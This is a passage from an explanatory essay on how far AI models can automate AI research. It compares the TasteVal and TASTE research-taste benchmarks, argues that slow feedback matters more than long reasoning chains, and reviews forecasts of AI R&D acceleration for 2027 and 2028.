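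Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring a run can take many hours, but much of it consists of separate checks, such as whether the error is still falling or whether a machine has stopped. The parts of a serving system have to work together and run fast on particular hardware. The difference suggests that the kind of task matters as well as its length, although the two kinds may also differ in how long they usually take.

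The 25% figure also suggests that slow feedback doesn't explain all the remaining failures. Agents can get fairly quick feedback on serving code by running it and measuring its speed, yet they still fail at most of these tasks.

### Two tests of research taste

AI researchers often call this kind of judgement "research taste". Two tests of it from 2026 have similar names and gave opposite results.

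In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn used eight open-ended AI research tasks. Todd gives the example of finding the best way to fine-tune a model, that is, to train it further for a specific purpose. The model decides which experiments to do and draws conclusions from the results. A fixed coding agent runs the experiments, so programming skill should matter little. Someone with good taste needs less computation to reach a given level of performance, and this gives a measure of efficiency:

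$$E = \frac{\text{compute the expert needed}}{\text{compute the model needed}}$$

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each task. On average, the model needed about 43% as much compute as the best human attempt ($E = 2.3$). Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, models would have matched the best human attempts three to four months before reaching $E = 2.3$.

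The other test is *TASTE* (August 2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to say which proposal in each pair is better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, while the estimate for humans is 77%. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 5.2 \text{ percentage points},$$

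so the best model was about two standard errors above chance, but more than three below the human estimate. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, a score somewhat below 50% can be bad luck, but the rerun gives no sign that models are getting better at this task.

| | TasteVal | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
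| What the model does | Designs experiments and interprets them | Chooses the better of two proposals |
| Who sets the goal | The researchers | Nobody, since the proposals differ in what they aim for |
| Feedback during the task | Results of the experiments | None |
| Standard of success | Measured performance and compute | Experts' opinions |
| Best result in the original study | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts | 60% agreement, against 77% for humans |

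Feedback during a task lets a model recover from a bad guess. If it predicts that a training method will work and the first experiment shows otherwise, it has wasted only one experiment. TASTE gives no such feedback, so a wrong first guess becomes the model's final answer.

Feedback also matters earlier, during training. Tasks like those in TasteVal produce a number that a program can use as a reward, so developers can give models a lot of practice at similar tasks. There are far fewer expert verdicts on research proposals, and it takes much longer to find out whether a verdict was right.

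The two tests also cover different parts of research judgement. TasteVal gives the model a goal and tests how well it designs studies to reach that goal. TASTE comes closer to testing how well a model chooses a question. TASTE's proposals are all about AI safety, where experts disagree about which problems matter, so a model might do better on proposals from a more settled field.

### Long chains or slow feedback

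Models' weakness at research judgement has two main explanations. One is that the reasoning is too long. To choose between two projects, a researcher has to foresee what each would find, how others would use the findings, and what that would let them do. The other is that training lacks a fast signal of success. Newsroom America writes in its summary that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is "ill-defined or slow to confirm".

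A rough calculation shows how much slow feedback delays learning. If one way of choosing projects succeeds 20% of the time and a better way 30%, a standard statistical test needs about 290 projects chosen in each way, or 580 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Done one after another, these would take four days if each result took ten minutes, but 290 years if each took six months. A company could get the answer in six months by running all the projects at once, but it would have to pay for all 580.

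Disagreement among experts adds to the cost, but not by as much. Suppose that each label is correct with probability $q$ and that mistakes are random. Any real difference between two options then shrinks by a factor of $2q-1$ in the labels, and the number of labels needed to detect it grows by

$$\frac{1}{(2q-1)^2}.$$

If $q$ is 0.77, this is about 3.4. Collecting three or four times as many labels is expensive but possible. But more labels don't help if the experts all make the same mistake.

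The tests suggest that research judgement is hard to automate more because its answers can't be checked quickly than because it needs long chains of reasoning. Models do worse than people at choosing between two proposals and at scoring a single argument, which are short tasks with no quick way to confirm the answer. But they beat the best expert attempts at designing experiments, where later decisions build on earlier results. If length were the main obstacle, models should do better on the short tasks.

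The speed-up that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics is weaker evidence of the same kind. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test built from unusual machine learning problems, and suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of setup. But it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

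None of these tests rules out length as an obstacle in a research programme that takes years. Nobody has measured models on such a programme. Feedback also comes late in long projects, so if a model failed, it would be hard to tell whether the length or the late feedback was the cause.

Slow feedback also seems more likely to delay automation than to prevent it. Todd argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, and that the usual training methods still work on hard-to-verify tasks, though they take longer. Todd expects skills that models learn on verifiable tasks to carry over to others, and estimates that progress on harder-to-verify tasks is only a couple of years behind. The rising scores on LMCA and the better evaluation designs at METR support this, since neither task gives a quick and certain signal. The TASTE rerun is evidence against it, and Todd accepts that research taste and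 conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than other abilities.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Forecasters who expect the gap to close soon rely mostly on how fast AI research is already moving. Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI is probably responsible for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR writes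 that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what a doubling would mean for individual researchers. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. Let $g$ be the earlier rate of progress and $g_a$ the part of it that came from algorithms. If the total rate doubles while computing power grows as before, algorithms must improve faster than they used to by a factor of

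$$\frac{g_a + g}{g_a} = 1 + \frac{g}{g_a}.$$

This factor is 3 if half of the earlier progress came from algorithms, and 2.5 if two thirds did. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, doubling the researchers' speed multiplies the rate of discovery by only the square root of two, so making discoveries 2 to 3 times faster requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times faster. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore puts the current speed-up at perhaps 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

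If AI let researchers do ten days' work in one day, the parts of their work that it cannot speed up must previously have taken at most a tenth of their time. This would not show that AI can do those parts. If choosing questions and interpreting results used to take 5% of a researcher's time, and AI could not speed up these human judgements, it could speed up the researcher's work at most twentyfold, however fast it did everything else.

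The forecasts for 2027 therefore depend on whether models acquire this judgement before it becomes the bottleneck. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Their main evidence is also an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision.

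Other evidence suggests slower progress. Naam calculates that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete in the company's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for scepticism about AI forecasts, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative evaluations and said that a fuller understanding needs much more work, but did not claim that the tasks would stay out of reach. Anson Ho of Epoch AI found in an earlier experiment that AI failed at every task he gave it from his own job, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

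Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. This may become harder as models improve. When GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the human solutions in the physics test, researchers could redo the calculation to check which answer was right. If a model and an expert disagreed about which of two research proposals was better, someone would have to fund both projects and wait for the results.
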